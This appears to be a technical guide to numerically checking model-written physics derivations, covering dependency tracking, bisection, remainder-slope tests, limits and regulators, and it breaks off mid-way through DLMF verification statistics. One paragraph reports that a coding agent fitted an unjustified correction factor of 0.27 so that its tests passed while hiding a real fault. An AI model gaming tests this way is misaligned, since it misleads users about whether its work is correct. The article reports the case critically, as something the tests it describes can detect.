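Long derivations often use one result in several places. Suppose the model goes on to calculate other properties of the oscillator. Let Z be the bottom sum in line 1. The free energy depends on Z, the heat capacity depends on the mean energy u, and the entropy depends on both u and the free energy. In suitable units:

- Free energy: f = −(ln Z)/x
- Heat capacity: c = −x² du/dx
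- Entropy: s = x(u − f)

These results form a dependency graph, with an arrow from each result to every result that uses it. The program works through the graph in an order that puts each result after its inputs. It recalculates each result from the inputs as the model stated them, even if they are wrong, and compares this with the model's own formula. For the oscillator with the original sign error, the values at x = 1 are:

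| Result | Inputs | Model's formula | Recalculated from the model's inputs | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | premise | 0.95952 | 0.95952 | 0.95952 | correct |
| f | Z | 0.04132 | 0.04132 | 0.04132 | correct |
| u | Z | 0.76894 | 1.08198 | 1.08198 | false in itself |
| c | u | 0.19661 | 0.19661 | 0.92067 | inherits the fault |
| s | u and f | 0.72762 | 0.72762 | 1.04066 | inherits the fault |

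The heat capacity is wrong by almost a factor of five, but the model derived it correctly from a wrong u, so only u needs repair. The adjacent check then leads to line 4 in the calculation of u.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a "native error" and an "accumulation error", which is a valid step based on a faulty one. In its method, a language model lists the earlier steps that each step needs, then judges the step using only those. This improved the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points. Grading schemes need the distinction too. For example, *LiveK12Bench* (2026) tells graders to count only source errors, not errors that spread from earlier steps.

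The list of dependencies can contain mistakes. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97 percent of the steps that other steps relied on, but 19 to 30 percent of those it listed were unnecessary. For a numerical check, an unnecessary input is usually harmless. A missing input often leaves a symbol without a value, so the program cannot run the test and the gap is easy to notice.

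In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use dependency order to check the reference solutions for a benchmark of 106 theoretical physics problems. For each step, they record the premises, the output and the earlier results it uses. They don't infer dependencies from the order of equations in the source paper, because an equation isn't always derived from the one before it. They run the calculations in dependency order and save the actual inputs and outputs. If a result disagrees with its check, they recheck its inputs and every step that depends on it. In the oscillator example, correcting u would mean rechecking c and s, while Z and f could stay as they are.

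In one problem in the benchmark, DeepSeek v4 Pro left out a term when it expanded a formula in two small quantities. The mistake carried into several later coefficients and, through them, into the final results. Correcting only the expanded formula would have left those coefficients and results wrong.

Programmers have long used the same idea to find bugs. Ehud Shapiro's *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983) introduced a method in which a debugger asks the programmer whether the results of individual parts of a program are correct. MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown's *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger* states the rule as "Bug = correct children + erroneous parent", where the children are the steps that the parent relies on. In an example from Insa and Silva's *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)* (2011), a faulty sorting program turns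 [1, 3] into [3, 1]. The programmer confirms that inserting 1 into the list [3] wrongly gives [3, 1], and that inserting 1 into an empty list correctly gives [1]. The first insertion relies only on the second, so the bug must be in the insertion code.

### After a logarithm or a change of variable

Sometimes a step changes the quantity that the derivation is calculating, so the values before and after it should differ. The oscillator derivation could have included these two lines:

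- Z = e^(−x/2)/(1−e^(−x))
- ln Z = −x/2 − ln(1−e^(−x))

At x = 1, the right sides are 0.95952 and −0.04132. To test the step, the program takes the logarithm of 0.95952, which is −0.04132. To check a line against the first line instead, it has to keep track of all such operations between the two.

Checking a derivative takes more than one value of the function. The mean energy u is minus the slope of ln Z, which the program can't compute from the value of ln Z at x = 1 alone. It can differentiate the formula or estimate the slope from two nearby points. With x = 0.999 and x = 1.001, the estimate for u agrees with 1.08198 to five decimals.

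If a step only replaces one variable with another, the program has to convert the sample point too. For y = e^x, it compares the old line at x = 1 with the new line at y = 2.71828. If the step changes the variable in a definite integral, the program should compare the values of the two integrals, or include the factor from the substitution if it compares the integrands. For example, substituting s = t² turns the integral of 2t·e^(t²) from 0 to 1 into the integral of e^s from 0 to 1, and both equal 1.71828. But at t = 0.7 the first integrand is 2.28524, while the second, at s = 0.49, is 1.63232. They differ by a factor of 2t = 1.4 because ds = 2t dt.

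### What the residual suggests about the cause

The size of a discrepancy can suggest its cause. Dividing the correct value by the wrong one at several sample points is a good start. A constant ratio of −1 suggests a wrong overall sign. A constant ratio of 2 or ½ suggests a lost or extra factor of 2, and π or 2π often comes from mismatched conventions, for example in a Fourier transform. After a logarithm, a missing factor appears as a constant difference instead, 0.693 for a factor of 2 and 1.145 for π.

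Some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found in model answers fit these patterns. In a calculation about rotations, DeepSeek v4 Pro gave one result as −M₁₃ instead of M₁₃, a ratio of −1. Qwen3.7-Max calculated the vibration frequencies of a string correctly but mistook their sum for the energy, which differs by a factor of 1/(α′p⁺). This ratio isn't a familiar number, but it changes only when α′ or p⁺ changes, which identifies the missing factor.

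If only one term in a sum is wrong, the difference between the two totals is a better check than their ratio, which may not be informative. A missing term leaves a residual equal to that term, and a term with the wrong sign leaves a residual of twice that term. In the expansion where DeepSeek v4 Pro lost a term, the missing term was −CQ/T, so doubling C or Q would double the residual, and doubling T would halve it.

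The oscillator error is harder to identify because the wrong sign is inside a denominator. The ratio of line 3 to line 4 is 1.41 at x = 1 and 10.3 at x = 0.1, and the error is not apparent from either ratio. At x = 1, subtracting the ½ that both lines share leaves 0.58198 and 0.26894. Their reciprocals are 1.71828 and 3.71828, which differ by 2. The reciprocals differ by 2 at every other x too, as happens when −1 becomes +1 in a denominator.

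Several mistakes can produce the same pattern, so the next step is to make the suspected correction and run the test again. Changing the sign in line 4 gives 1.08198, which agrees with line 3. Cleve and Zeller (2000) apply the same principle to software in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, where proving that something caused a failure means removing it and seeing whether the failure disappears.

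Their method, delta debugging, automates this kind of experiment by running a program with different subsets of the recent changes to find a small set that makes it fail. In one case, it found the change responsible among 8,721 changes to a debugger in 470 tests. Grouping the changes by function cut this to 97 tests. When every change depends on the ones before it, as each line does in a derivation that forms a single chain, the method reduces to bisection.

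### When the values are uncertain

Some expressions are hard to evaluate accurately, so equal expressions can give slightly different values. The tolerance should be at least the sum of the possible errors in the two values. For example, if one value may be off by 0.001 and the other by 0.002, the tolerance should be at least 0.003.

Small discrepancies can add up along the chain. With a tolerance of 0.003, each of 64 steps could change the value by 0.002 and pass the adjacent check, while the two ends differ by 0.128. Comparing the ends catches this even when every step passes. If the values drift slowly, bisection stops at the step where the total drift crosses the tolerance, and that step may be no worse than the others. An adjacent check on it shows whether it contains a large jump. Deliberate approximations need their own error budget, which the next section covers.

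The error may also be random. A program often has to estimate an integral over many variables by averaging over random points. Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, which means it is typically off by about that much. The difference between two independent estimates then has a standard error of 0.014. The oscillator error of 0.313 would still be obvious, but a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance. For 0.02 to be four standard errors, each estimate would need eight times as many random points.

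If comparisons have random errors, one wrong result can send bisection into the wrong half of the chain. If each comparison has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all six comparisons in a 64-step search are right only 53 percent of the time. Repeating each comparison five times and taking the majority result raises this to 95 percent, but takes 30 comparisons. According to *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009), such repetition adds a logarithmic factor to the number of comparisons.

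*Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) analyses a more efficient approach. The program gives each step a weight representing the probability that the fault is there. After each comparison, it multiplies the weights of the steps consistent with the verdict by 1 − p and the others by p, where p is the chance of a wrong verdict. It then chooses the comparison that splits the total weight most evenly.

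In the oscillator derivation, each of the four steps starts with a weight of 25 percent. Suppose p is 10 percent, line 3 agrees with line 1, and line 4 disagrees. The step from line 3 to line 4 then has a weight of 75 percent. If new, independent comparisons of the same two lines have the same results, its weight rises to 96 percent.

For n possible steps, the search takes about log₂(n)/(1 − H(p)) comparisons, plus smaller terms that depend on how certain the result has to be. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a verdict that is wrong with probability p, and measures how much information the noise destroys. With 64 steps and p = 10 percent, the formula gives about 11 comparisons, although the smaller terms matter in a chain this short. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a lower bound with the same leading term, so no method can do much better on long chains.

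These results require errors to be independent, and in numerical tests they often aren't. Comparing lines 3 and 4 at x = 20 in double precision gives the same false pass every time. Repeating a test helps only if something changes, such as using new sample points or more digits.

### Choosing between bisection and a full sweep

Bisection saves the most checking in long derivations. Insa and Silva compared debugging strategies on 28 programs, placing the bug in each possible position in turn. Going through the parts one after another required checking 51 percent of them on average, while Shapiro's version of bisection required checking 15 percent. In the largest program, which had 4,619 parts, going in order took about 2,310 checks (50 percent) and bisection took about 13 (0.28 percent). In the smallest, which had five parts, the averages were 56 and 47 percent.

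But those questions go to a person, whose time is scarce. A computer can evaluate most lines of a derivation in a fraction of a second, so checking every line is usually better than bisecting. A full sweep finds every false step visible at the sample point, including errors that cancel later. The checks can also run in parallel, whereas each comparison in a bisection depends on the one before.

Bisection makes sense when each evaluation is slow or someone has to translate every line into code by hand. If each evaluation takes ten minutes, a 64-step chain takes nearly 11 hours to sweep on one machine and about 80 minutes to bisect. Once bisection finds a false step, sweeping the lines before it shows whether it was the first. If bisection ends at step 7, that sweep adds only a handful of evaluations.

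Lines that the program cannot evaluate make either method less precise. If line 4 of the oscillator derivation were untestable, comparing lines 3 and 5 would show that there was an error between them, but not which of the two steps introduced it. Git similarly skips untestable versions and, if necessary, ends with a list of versions that could be the first bad one. Its developers found that untestable versions tend to occur in clusters, so after skipping one, Git usually tests a version further away.

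## How do you check an approximation or a limit?

Few derivations in physics stay exact from start to finish. With the sign in line 4 corrected, the oscillator's mean energy is u = ½ + 1/(e^x−1). A natural next line gives its value at high temperature, where x is small:

u ≈ 1/x + x/12

The term 1/x is the classical mean energy, kT, in units of ħω, and x/12 is the first quantum correction. The two sides differ at every x even when the line is correct, so no single tolerance separates right from wrong for every x. With a tolerance of 0.1 percent, the correct line fails at x = 1, because it is off by 0.125 percent. A false version with x/6 instead of x/12 passes at x = 0.1, because it is off by 0.083 percent.

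### How fast the remainder shrinks

The *remainder* is the difference between an exact expression and its approximation. Its size at one point means little, but you can test how fast it shrinks as x approaches 0. The next term in the expansion of u is −x³/720, so for small x the remainder should be proportional to x³, written O(x³). Halving x should then divide the remainder by 2³ = 8.

| x | Remainder with x/12 | Remainder with x/6 |
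|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0334 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0167 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0083 |

Halving x twice reduces the correct remainder by a factor of 7.98 and then 7.99. With x/6, the remainder only halves each time, because the mistake leaves an error of about x/12. On a log-log graph, a remainder proportional to x^p is a straight line with slope p, so the two columns give slopes of 3 and 1. You can calculate the slope from two points by taking the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the remainder falls when x halves.

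Dividing the correct remainder by x³ gives values that approach 0.001389, or 1/720, the size of the next coefficient. *Asymptotic expansion of the difference of two Mahler measures* (2011) checks an expansion in powers of 1/n this way, one coefficient at a time. It subtracts the earlier terms from the exact value, multiplies what is left by n^k and examines the limit for large n. The coefficients there depend on n mod 3, so a single sequence would jump between three values, and each case needs its own sequence.

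You can also use the slope to detect a coefficient that was tuned to fit. The formula 1/x + 0.08198x agrees with u to five decimals at x = 1, where the correct approximation is off by 0.00136. But the tuned formula's remainder only halves, from 0.00026 to 0.00013, when x is halved from 0.2 to 0.1.

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a coding agent, Claude Code, that did something similar while writing software to predict how galaxies cluster. Two of its nine outputs were off by 1 to 2 percent. The agent searched for a correction factor between 0 and 1 and found that 0.27 brought every error below 1 percent. All the tests then passed, but they used the same cosmological parameters as the fit. Nothing in the theory corresponds to 0.27, and the correct formula needed no tuned factor. Setting the factor to zero pushed the errors back above 1 percent, which showed that the factor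 was compensating for a fault elsewhere.

### Choosing the points and the order

The sample points have to be small enough for the first neglected term to dominate, but large enough for the remainder to exceed the rounding error. Between x = 8 and x = 4, the correct remainder falls by a factor of only 4.5. At x = 0.001 the remainder is 1.4 × 10⁻¹², but line 3 subtracts e^(−x) from 1, and in double precision rounding in that step can shift u by up to 5 × 10⁻¹¹. On a logarithmic graph, the points follow a slope of 3 down to about x = 0.002, then scatter and rise. Calculating with 30 digits lowers the smallest usable x to a few millionths.

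Derivations often don't state the order of an approximation. *HARDMath2* (Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 211 applied mathematics problems that students wrote to test language models. The students soon found that asking for an expansion without giving the order was ambiguous. The benchmark compares a model's formula with the reference formula at random values between 1 and 2. If the reference is 1/x + x/12, its value at x = 1.5 is 0.7917. A model that adds the next correct term gets 0.7870, so it could be marked wrong even though its answer is more accurate. The students checked the reference formulas separately, against full numerical solutions.

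When a derivation doesn't state the order, "≈" can fairly be read to mean that the remainder becomes negligible compared with the last term kept. For the oscillator, the remainder divided by x should go to zero. This ratio is 0.00022, 0.00006 and 0.00001 at the three points in the table, but with x/6 it stays near 0.083.

Some approximations come with a bound, which makes them easier to test because the bound replaces "≈" with an inequality. *A Simple Randomized Estimator for Harmonic Numbers and Logarithms* (2017) uses an expansion of the digamma function whose remainder is always smaller than the first neglected term and has the same sign. When the argument is 4, the remainder is 97 percent of that term. The oscillator expansion has the same property, so u must lie between 1/x + x/12 − x³/720 and 1/x + x/12 for every positive x. At x = 1 these limits are 1.08194 and 1.08333, and u is 1.08198.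 If x/12 were mistakenly written as x/6, the lower limit would be 1.16528, which is greater than u, so testing this one point would reveal the error.

Inequalities that hold only up to an unspecified constant are harder to check by sampling. *O-Forge* (2025) proves them instead. A language model splits the range of the variables into parts, and Mathematica tries to prove the inequality on each part. Mathematica reports only whether it succeeded, so nobody can check the proof separately.

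### A second parameter, a derivative or no exact value

An approximation with two parameters may hold at each fixed value of one parameter but get worse as that parameter approaches a special point. *A novel asymptotic technique for integrals involving the Hankel contour* (2026) gives a formula for large λ that should be equally good for every positive α, including values near the difficult point α = 1. The paper tests this by multiplying the error by λ^(5/2), which should cancel the predicted rate of decrease. The product levels off both at α = 5 and along the path α = 1 + 1/√λ, which approaches 1 as λ grows.

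The slope test can check derivatives too. If u is minus the slope of ln Z, then ln Z(x+h) − ln Z(x) + uh should shrink as h². At x = 1, halving h from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces it from 0.0043 to 0.0011, about a quarter of its earlier value. With the false u from line 4, its size falls from 0.027 to 0.015, which is still a little more than half. *Tidal turbine array optimisation using the adjoint approach* (2013) used this test on a program that calculates how the output of a group of turbines changes with their positions. It repeated the test in many random directions, since testing one component of a gradient may not reveal an error in another.

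When no exact value is available for comparison, you may still be able to test the approximation against an exact identity. *Numerical and Asymptotic Aspects of Parabolic Cylinder Functions* tests several expansions through the Wronskian, a combination of two solutions of a differential equation and their derivatives whose value is known. This test misses errors that leave the Wronskian unchanged, such as doubling one solution and halving the other.

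### Limits

A program can test a limit by evaluating the expression at points closer and closer to the limit point. For example, the line "xu → 1 as x → 0" expresses the classical result. The program can't evaluate xu at x = 0, because u is infinite there. At x = 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, xu is 1.01330, 1.00333 and 1.00083, which is consistent with a limit of 1.

Richardson extrapolation uses these same values to estimate the limit more accurately. The error in xu is proportional to x², so it falls by a factor of 4 when x halves. Multiplying the second value by 4, subtracting the first and dividing by 3 cancels most of the error and gives 1.00001. If A(h) is the value at distance h from the limit point and its error shrinks as h^p, the general formula is (2^p A(h/2) − A(h))/(2^p − 1).

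You can find p from the sequence even if you don't know the limit. The first two values of xu differ by 0.00997, and the second and third differ by 0.00250. The ratio of these differences is 3.99, close to 2², so p is 2. Kjelgaard Mikkelsen and López-Villellas (2024), in *The need for accuracy and smoothness in numerical simulations*, recommend checking this ratio before trusting any extrapolated value or error estimate. When they integrated e^x with the trapezoidal rule, which adds up the areas of narrow strips under the curve, the ratio approached 4. For √x, which is infinitely steep at 0, it approached 2.83, so extrapolating with p = 2 would have been wrong. In a simulation of ions with forces that dropped abruptly to zero at a certain distance, the ratio never settled, so extrapolation was not justified.

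Extrapolation also works for sequences of whole numbers. *Graphs in perturbation theory* (2018) derives formulas for how the coefficients of certain series grow and checks the formulas by extrapolating from the first 100 coefficients.

A limit can depend on the direction of approach. Let t = kT/ħω, which is 1/x. As t approaches zero from above, e^(−1/t) vanishes (it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at t = 0.05), but from below it grows without bound (about 5 × 10⁸ at t = −0.05). Temperature is positive here, so only the limit from above is relevant. If a line gives a limit without a direction and both signs are possible, the program has to try both.

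When a line contains two limits, their order can also matter. The oscillator's heat capacity depends only on x = ħω/kT. If ω goes to zero at a fixed temperature, x goes to zero and the heat capacity approaches its classical value of 1. If the temperature goes to zero at a fixed ω, x grows without limit and the heat capacity approaches 0. If both shrink in proportion, with x fixed at 1, the heat capacity stays at 0.92067. A program that shrinks every small parameter at once can therefore return any value between 0 and 1. It should follow the order in the derivation, finishing the inner limit before it moves the outer one.

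### Infinite sums, integrals and random sampling

To evaluate an infinite sum, a program adds a finite number of terms and estimates the rest. The bottom sum in line 1 is a geometric series, so keeping only the first N terms causes a relative error of exactly e^(−Nx). For an error of 10⁻¹², N has to be about 27.6/x, which is 28 terms at x = 1 and 2,764 at x = 0.01.

Other series converge much more slowly. After N terms of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., the remaining terms add up to about 1/N, so a million terms give only six decimals. Adding an estimate of the remainder improves the result. The first ten terms add up to 1.54977, and adding 1/N − 1/(2N²) gives 1.64477, close to the exact 1.64493. Stopping as soon as the terms become small can give a wrong answer. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, but a program that stops when the terms reach one millionth would give 14.4. Doubling the number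 of terms reveals the problem, because the sum grows by about 0.69 each time.

The same applies to integrals with infinite limits. The energy of thermal radiation involves the integral of s³/(e^s−1) from 0 to infinity, which is π⁴/15, or about 6.494. Stopping at s = 30 leaves out only about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

A Monte Carlo estimate, which averages over random samples, has a standard error of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of one sample and N is the number of samples. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many samples.

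Suppose a program estimates the oscillator's mean energy by picking levels at random with the correct probabilities. At x = 1, the standard deviation σ of the sampled energies is 0.96, so about 150 samples are enough to detect the error of 0.313 in line 4 at four standard errors. The remainder of the high-temperature approximation at x = 1 is only 0.00136, and detecting it at the same level takes about 8 million samples. At x = 0.1, the remainder is smaller and the energies vary more, so about 8 × 10¹⁴ samples would be needed. A slope test with independent Monte Carlo estimates is therefore rarely practical. Using the same random samples for both sides can help because much of the noise cancels, and sampling the difference directly can also help.

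The standard error is also meaningless if σ is infinite. The average of 1/√s for random s between 0 and 1 is 2, but its standard deviation is infinite because rare values of s near zero contribute so much. The program would still report a finite standard error calculated from its samples.

### Divergent series, exponentials and logarithms

The first few terms of many divergent series in physics are excellent approximations. For example, the integral of e^(−s)/(1+εs) over s from 0 to infinity has the expansion 1 − ε + 2ε² − 6ε³ + ... for small ε, where the coefficient of εⁿ has size n!. At ε = 0.1, the integral is 0.915633 to six decimal places.

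| Last power kept | Error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| ε² | 0.0044 |
| ε⁵ | 0.00043 |
| ε⁹ | 0.00018 |
| ε¹⁵ | 0.00079 |
| ε²⁰ | 0.016 |
| ε²⁵ | 1.1 |

The terms shrink until n is about 1/ε and then grow. Stopping just before the smallest term gives the smallest error, which for this series is about half that term, or about 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.05. *Hyperasymptotics and the Linear Boundary Layer Problem* (Boyd, 2005) explains why a series of this kind diverges in a simple model of a boundary layer, and shows that the error at the best stopping point is proportional to e^(−constant/ε).

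The right test for such a series is therefore to fix the number of terms and shrink ε, rather than add terms at a fixed ε. If we stop at ε², the error falls from 0.0044 at ε = 0.1 to 0.00063 at ε = 0.05, a factor of 6.9, and the factor for each halving approaches 8 as ε shrinks. *Complete Asymptotic Expansion of the Additive Mertens Sum* (2026) proves that its expansion is valid at every fixed order but never converges, because its coefficients grow like n!.

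A power series in t cannot capture a term such as e^(−1/t), because the term shrinks faster than any power of t as t falls to zero, so all its coefficients are zero. The mean energy of the cold oscillator contains such terms. It is ½ + e^(−x) + e^(−2x) + ..., with x = 1/t. The false line 4 gives ½ + e^(−x) − e^(−2x) + ..., so it passes any test of the statement u ≈ ½ + e^(−x), even one that measures how fast the remainder shrinks. To distinguish line 4 from line 3, the program has to subtract ½ + e^(−x) and multiply the remainder by e^(2x). At x = 5, line 3 gives 1.007 and line 4 gives −0.993.

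Logarithms cause the opposite problem because they change slowly. Halving 1/log n requires squaring n, for example from a thousand to a million. *NeuralCert* (2026) derives an expansion in which another correction could outweigh the 1/log k term. It therefore treats any coefficient fitted to that term as a numerical observation until someone proves an error estimate.

Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, ran into slow logarithms with a formula by Gemini Deep Think. It gives the power that a loop of cosmic string, a hypothetical thread of energy left over from the early universe, emits as gravitational waves at its Nth harmonic. For large N, the power is proportional to 1/(N² sin²α) times the sum

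γ + ln(πN) + ln(sin α) + cos α · ln(tan(α/2))

where γ is about 0.577 and α is an angle describing the loop. The last two terms do not depend on N, but they remain important because ln(πN) grows so slowly. At α = 30°, leaving them out makes the result 27 percent too large even at N = 1,000. Brenner and colleagues found that they needed this next order for good agreement with the exact series. They compared the two at N = 10, 100 and 1,000. The formula came closer and closer, while at N = 10 the exact values still oscillated around it.

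### Regulators and delta functions

Intermediate results in quantum field theory are often infinite. A regulator is an extra parameter that keeps them finite until the infinities cancel. Dimensional regularization uses ε as the regulator by working in 4 − 2ε dimensions, where infinities appear as poles such as 1/ε. A program can't set ε to zero, but it can test the expansion around the pole.

The gamma function Γ(ε), which appears in many of these integrals, is approximately 1/ε − γ for small ε. The remainder is 0.091 at ε = 0.1 and 0.047 at ε = 0.05, so it roughly halves when ε does, as an O(ε) remainder should. If a model writes +γ instead, the remainder is −1.06 and then −1.11, so it doesn't shrink, even though the 1/ε pole is correct. Comparing only the poles would miss this error, which changes the finite part, usually the part that experiments can measure.

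Dropping a term of order ε too early has the same effect. For example, the number of dimensions, 4 − 2ε, approaches 4 as ε goes to 0. If a later line divides it by ε, the correct result is 4/ε − 2, but replacing it with 4 beforehand gives 4/ε and loses the −2. The test for the approximate step should therefore account for how later lines use the result.

A delta function δ(s) is zero everywhere except at s = 0, where it is infinitely high, and its total area is 1. To check a line that contains one, the program multiplies both sides by a smooth function and integrates, because evaluating δ(s) at sample points is useless. For example, ε/(π(s²+ε²)) should approach δ(s) as ε goes to zero. Multiplied by e^(−s²) and integrated over all s, it gives 0.896 at ε = 0.1 and 0.989 at ε = 0.01, approaching 1, the value of e^(−s²) at s = 0. If the line were missing the π, the integral would approach 3.14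 instead.

Testing with one smooth function isn't enough. A symmetric function such as e^(−s²) has zero slope at s = 0, so integrating against it cannot reveal a stray derivative of δ(s). Integrating against a shifted function such as e^(−(s−0.3)²) can reveal it, because the slope at s = 0 is nonzero.

In Brenner and colleagues' derivation, part of the integrand turns into a delta function for large N, and a small cutoff keeps the rest finite. The formulas that follow are easy to test numerically, and one of them is wrong as printed. At α = 90° and N = 1,000, the line before it implies that the integral is 108.4, the wrong line gives 216.9, and the next line gives 108.4 again. The final formula is correct, but comparing each line with the next finds both false steps, the one that introduces an extra factor of 2 and the one that removes it.

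### Terms dropped on physical grounds

Physicists often drop a term because it is "small" without stating an order. The first check is whether it is smaller than every term they keep. At high temperature, the ½ in u = ½ + 1/(e^x−1) is much smaller than u. Dropping it is fine if the next line is u ≈ 1/x, but inconsistent if a later line keeps x/12, because at x = 0.1 the ½ is sixty times as large as x/12.

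The approximation also has to suit the system. For the vibration of a nitrogen molecule at room temperature, x is about 11, so the high-temperature formula gives 1.01 instead of 0.50, even though it is correct for small x. A program can catch this only if someone supplies realistic values for the physical quantities.

Lu and colleagues warn that language models may apply perturbation theory, which treats part of a problem as a small correction, without checking the condition that justifies it. In quantum mechanics, the coupling between two states must be much smaller than the difference between their energies. For two states with energies 0 and 1 and a coupling v, perturbation theory gives −v² for the lower energy. When v = 0.1, this is −0.0100, close to the exact value of −0.0099. When v = 1, the condition fails, and perturbation theory gives −1 instead of −0.618.

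If the derivation has no explicit small parameter, the program can create one by multiplying the dropped term by a factor λ. As λ goes from 1 to 0, the difference between the full and simplified results should go to zero. The difference at λ = 1 is the error the simplification causes in the actual problem.

### Akhmerov's expansion for short junctions

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors connected through a small region of another material. Its energy depends on the difference φ between the phases of the superconductors. For very short junctions, Beenakker's formula gives an energy proportional to the superconducting gap Δ, the energy needed to excite a superconductor. *Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (Akhmerov, 2026) presents the next correction, which AI coding agents derived. It has the form Δ²(A log Δ + B), where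 A and B depend on φ and on the junction.

The paper states that the remainder is o(Δ²), meaning that the remainder divided by Δ² goes to zero as Δ does. This doesn't predict a particular slope, so Akhmerov tested the limit directly. He took three random models of a junction, calculated their energy without expanding in Δ, subtracted the expansion and divided the difference by Δ². In all three models, the quotient fell towards zero as Δ shrank.

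The test is sensitive to every term. A wrong B would leave a constant, a wrong A would leave something that grows like log Δ, and an error in Beenakker's term would grow like 1/Δ. But A and B should not be compared separately with another calculation, because measuring Δ in different units changes log Δ by a constant, and B changes to compensate.

The calculation without the expansion uses the same general energy formula as the expansion, so comparing the two does not test that formula. Akhmerov had the numbered equations verified in Lean, but this proof takes the effect of the leads, the long superconducting wires on either side, as an input. A separate numerical check with Kwant, a program that simulates electron flow, covers part of that gap because it gave the same values for this effect.

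The order of limits matters here too. The leads must become infinitely long before Δ goes to zero. A lead of finite length has separate energy levels, and once Δ is smaller than the spacing between them, the expansion of the energy starts at order Δ² instead of Δ. A program that kept the length fixed while shrinking Δ would flag the correct expansion as false. Akhmerov avoided this by calculating the effect of infinite leads exactly.

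The derivation also splits an integral over frequency at an arbitrary cutoff Λ. Each part contains terms in 1/Λ and log Λ, which cancel when the parts are added. A program can test this by doubling a small Λ and checking whether the total stays nearly the same. The expansion does not cover a channel that lets every electron through when φ = π. Close to that case, the sample points would need a much smaller Δ.

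### Splitting a derivation at its approximate steps

Ordinary bisection doesn't work across an approximate step, because every expression after that step differs slightly from the first one. With a tight tolerance, the search stops at the approximation, even if it is valid, and never reaches a real error later in the derivation. With a loose tolerance, the search may miss that error.

The solution is to cut the chain at each approximate step. With the sign error corrected, the oscillator derivation might continue like this:

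- Line 5: u = (e^x+1)/(2(e^x−1))
- Line 6: u ≈ 1/x + x/12
- Line 7: u ≈ (x²+12)/(12x)
- Line 8: c ≈ 1 − x²/12

Lines 1 to 5 form one exact stretch. The step to line 6 is the only new approximation, and the program checks it with the slope test. Lines 6 to 8 form a second exact stretch, because line 7 only rearranges line 6, and line 8 follows from line 7 by the definition of the heat capacity, c = −x² du/dx. Here the program compares each line with line 6 instead of line 1. At x = 1, lines 6 and 7 both give 1.08333. If line 7 had 6 in place of 12 in the numerator, it would give 0.58333 and fail at any sensible tolerance. In a longer stretch, bisection works as before, with the first expression of the stretch as the reference.

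You can also turn the approximation into an equation by keeping the remainder. *Taylor Series and Series Convergence* (Felder, 2015) does this for erfc(x), a function from statistics. Integration by parts gives the first term of its series plus an integral that equals the remainder. At x = 2, the term is 0.005167 and the integral is −0.000489, and they add up to erfc(2) = 0.004678. For the oscillator, line 6 becomes u = 1/x + x/12 + R, and the program calculates R as u − 1/x − x/12. If the later lines all carry R along, the whole chain is exact and needs no cuts. Models rarely write derivations this way, so the checker usually has to add R itself.

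Later steps can change the size of the remainder. In line 8, differentiating and multiplying by −x² turns −x³/720 into x⁴/240, so the remainder of c should fall by a factor of 16 when x halves. Between x = 0.4 and 0.2, it falls by a factor of 15.9. But a remainder that is tiny and oscillates rapidly can have a large derivative, so the order should be tested again after differentiating. Subtraction is also risky. If a later line subtracts 1/x + x/12 from u, line 6 gives zero, while the correct result is about −x³/720.

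An error budget adds up the errors from several approximations. Suppose line 9 simplifies line 8 to c ≈ 1. At x = 0.1, the approximation in line 6 contributes an error of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to c, and dropping x²/12 contributes 8.333 × 10⁻⁴. Line 9 may therefore differ from the exact heat capacity by up to about 8.34 × 10⁻⁴. The actual difference is 8.33 × 10⁻⁴, which is within the budget. If it were 0.002, at least one step would contain an error that the stated approximations do not explain.

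## How often does the test give the wrong verdict?

To measure how often a numerical test gives the wrong verdict, we need formulas whose truth is already known. Nearly all the formulas in the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), an online reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, should be true, because mathematicians have edited and proofread it for years. Most test failures on the DLMF should therefore be false alarms. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest test of this kind on it.

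### The DLMF test

Their program translated the library's LaTeX into code for two computer algebra systems, Mathematica and Maple. It split chained equalities into neighbouring pairs and left out approximations, asymptotic formulas and anything with an ellipsis. Each system first tried to simplify the difference between the two sides to zero, and formulas went on to the numerical test only if this failed.

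In that test, each variable took ten values: ±½, ±3/2, ±2 and four complex numbers of size 1. The program tried every combination that satisfied the recorded constraints, up to 300 calculations per formula, and stopped any computation that ran for more than 30 seconds. A formula passed only if its two sides differed by less than 0.001 every time. The results for Mathematica were:

| Stage | Number |
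|---|---|
| Formulas in the library | 9,977 |
| Test cases after splitting and filtering | 6,623 |
| Translated into code | 4,713 |
| Confirmed symbolically | 1,235 |
| Tried numerically | 3,474 |
| Passed | 784 |
| Failed | 1,784 |
| Timed out | 655 |
| Stopped by a software error | 180 |

The formulas come from a carefully edited reference work, but of those that either passed or failed, 69 percent failed. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute most of the failures to missing constraints and branch cuts, which led the program to test true formulas at values where they don't apply. They do not break down all 1,784 failures by cause, so the exact share of false alarms is unknown.

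A control test gives a better estimate. The researchers also ran the numerical test on the 1,235 equations that Mathematica had already confirmed symbolically, and 94 of them (7.6 percent) failed:

- In 79 cases, Mathematica returned "Indeterminate" or infinity, typically because a sample value fell on a point where the formula is undefined.
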